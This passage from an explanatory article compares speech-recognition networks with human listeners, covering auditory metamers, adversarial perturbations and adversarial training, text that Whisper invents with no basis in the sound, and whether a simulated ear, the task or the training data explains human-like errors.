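A metamer produces the same response in a network as the original recording, though it sounds completely different to people. An adversarial perturbation does the opposite. It is a tiny change to a recording that people barely notice, if at all, but that is designed to change a network's output.

A simplified example shows how such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose a network's score for a word is a weighted sum of the 32,000 pressure values in two seconds of sound, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If each value shifts by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score, the total increase is 32,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 3.2. If the values shift by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only about 0.02. Real networks are not simple sums, but the example explains why a network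 can tolerate ordinary hiss and still fail on noise designed to cause errors.

Adversarial perturbations show that a network's answer can depend on details that don't affect what people hear, but not how much the network uses those details on ordinary recordings. The comparison with listeners is also unequal, as in the metamer test, because the designer of a perturbation can examine the network's weights but has no equivalent access to a listener's auditory system.

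Adversarial training can make a network more resistant to perturbations. New perturbations are created throughout training, and the network learns to give the correct answer despite them. Feather and colleagues trained both of their auditory networks this way, adding the perturbations either to the waveform or to the output of the simulated cochlea, and then made new metamers.

Training the models with perturbed waveforms made their metamers significantly more recognisable to people in four of five cases. Perturbing the output of the simulated cochlea helped more, and did so in every case. Random perturbations of the same size brought no such benefit. Many metamers from the models' late stages remained unrecognisable whatever the training.

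Across all the auditory networks, those that resisted perturbations better also had metamers that were more recognisable to people, with a correlation of 0.63. This came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, greater resistance did not clearly go with more recognisable metamers. Something about the training made the networks discard information more as people do, but greater resistance to perturbations doesn't seem to be the reason.

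The metamer results come from two networks that classify each sound as one word from a fixed list. Neither network outputs sentences, so the results can't show how Whisper's decoder would respond to metamers.

### Text with no basis in the sound

Some recognisers output fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, cites a study in which about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented sentences, 38% of them with explicitly harmful content. This rate depends heavily on the recordings, because background sounds can trigger invented sentences.

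The decoder explains how this can happen. Whisper's decoder writes a transcript one piece at a time, and the probability of the whole text is

P(text | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | audio, w₁) × P(w₃ | audio, w₁, w₂) × …

where each w is a piece of text. Every piece after the first depends on both the audio and what the decoder has already written. The two don't combine by a fixed rule inside the network, but it helps to treat them as separate sources of evidence and multiply their odds.

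Suppose the decoder has output "thank", and the text alone makes "you" 50 times as probable as "heavens". If the speaker clearly said "heavens", the sound might favour that word by 5,000 to 1, making it 100 times as probable as "you" overall. If the recording contains only the hum of a fan, the sound might favour neither word, so "you" remains 50 times as probable. The decoder then uses "you" as part of the transcript when it chooses the next word, so one invented word can lead to a whole invented sentence.

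The decoder has to learn from examples to end the text when the speech ends. Web transcripts that include unspoken words, such as speakers' names, instead train it to write words that are not in the audio.

Because the length of Whisper's text is only loosely tied to the length of the recording, its decoder can get stuck repeating itself. wav2vec 2.0 can write at most one letter for every 20 milliseconds of sound, so it can't produce a paragraph from one second of noise. Readers will also notice its gibberish more easily than a plausible but wrong sentence from Whisper.

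Listeners also use context to fill in missing speech. Warren's students heard the [s] in "legislatures" even though a cough had replaced it. But the rest of the word left almost no other possibility, and the students did not hear new sentences in the cough.

Invented text matters to the question of cues because the same process can produce correct words. A transcript may be right when the decoder has used the sound very little. One way to measure this would be to calculate the probability of each word twice, once with the recording and once with speech-free noise in its place, keeping the earlier text the same:

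contribution of the sound = log₂ P(word | recording, earlier text) − log₂ P(word | noise, earlier text)

If a word has a probability of 0.9 with the recording and 0.6 without it, the sound contributes about 0.6 bits. If the probability without the recording is 0.001, the sound contributes about 9.8 bits. A word error rate would count both words as equally correct. This measure could overstate the importance of the recording, because a decoder that recognises the noise as silence may favour ending the text, which would lower the probability of every word.

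PARROT's results don't establish how much Whisper relies on the sound. Unlike Whisper, PARROT has no decoder that uses the text it has already produced, and non-words remove most of the help that such a decoder would give. Testing Whisper on the same non-words would be informative, particularly if Whisper replaced them with similar-sounding real words.

### A human-like ear, task or training set?

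PARROT includes an imitation of the inner ear, and it was trained on a task and a large body of speech that are at least roughly like those of human listeners. Any of these three similarities might explain why its errors look human.

A simulated ear is not enough by itself to make a network recognise sounds as people do. Elbanna and McDermott adapted theirs from Feather and colleagues, whose networks also started with a simulated cochlea and still treated noise-like sounds as words. The human-like ear may have helped a little. The metamers of one standard auditory network were easier for other networks to recognise than those of a comparable vision network, and Feather and colleagues suggest this could be because all the auditory networks shared the same first stage.

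It is less clear whether such a detailed model of the ear is necessary. *DeepSpeech models show Human-like Performance and Processing of Cochlear Implant Inputs* (2024) reports that a recurrent network that learned to identify speech sounds from ordinary spectrograms of audiobooks responded in a human-like way to simulated cochlear implant speech. A cochlear implant is a device that stimulates the hearing nerve electrically. The result suggests that such a model is unnecessary, at least for speech that has already lost most of its fine detail.

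The need for detail probably varies with the task. Saddler and McDermott (2024) trained networks on several hearing tasks using different simulations of the ear's nerve signals, only some of which preserved the signals' precise timing. They concluded that the importance of precise timing depends on the task. The McGovern Institute's *For healthy hearing, timing matters* (2024) describes how such models could also predict the effects of different kinds of hearing loss, since an experimenter can damage the simulated ear and measure what the network can no longer do.

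Whether a recogniser is trained to output letters or speech sounds seems to matter little, since both versions of PARROT were close to the listeners. Learning without labels does not guarantee human-like perception either. Feather and colleagues found that late-stage metamers from self-supervised image networks were about as unrecognisable to people as those from networks trained with labels, though they did not test self-supervised speech networks such as wav2vec 2.0.

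Good evidence shows that training data can determine which errors a network makes. *Small Neural Networks as Models of Cross-Linguistic Speech Perception* (2026) reports that small networks trained to classify Spanish vowels misidentified Catalan vowels in the same way as adults whose main language is Spanish. Jiang and colleagues' recognisers compensated for different sound changes depending on whether they were trained on English or French. In both cases the errors followed the language of the training speech, as they do for people. The training language explains differences between groups of listeners better than it explains what all listeners have in common.

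Among these explanations, context has the most direct support, because Elbanna and McDermott changed PARROT's access to it while keeping the simulated ear and the training task the same. However, context may simply have made PARROT more accurate. Nobody appears to have varied the ear, the task and the data in the same way.

Such an experiment would need eight networks. Four would start with a simulated cochlea and four with an ordinary spectrogram. In each group of four, two would learn to transcribe speech sounds, and two would be self-supervised, learning to fill in hidden stretches of audio. One network of each pair would train on audiobooks and the other on conversations in crowded rooms. The self-supervised networks would also need a small output layer, trained on the same transcribed speech, to produce answers.

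All eight networks could transcribe the same non-words as the listeners, with noise added for the more accurate networks until their error rates were equal. If only the networks with a simulated cochlea shared the listeners' confusions, the cochlea would be the better explanation. If the networks trained on speech in crowded rooms shared them with or without the simulated cochlea, the training data would be the better explanation. Generating metamers for all eight networks would then show whether the network whose errors were most like the listeners' had also learned to ignore the same acoustic differences as people.
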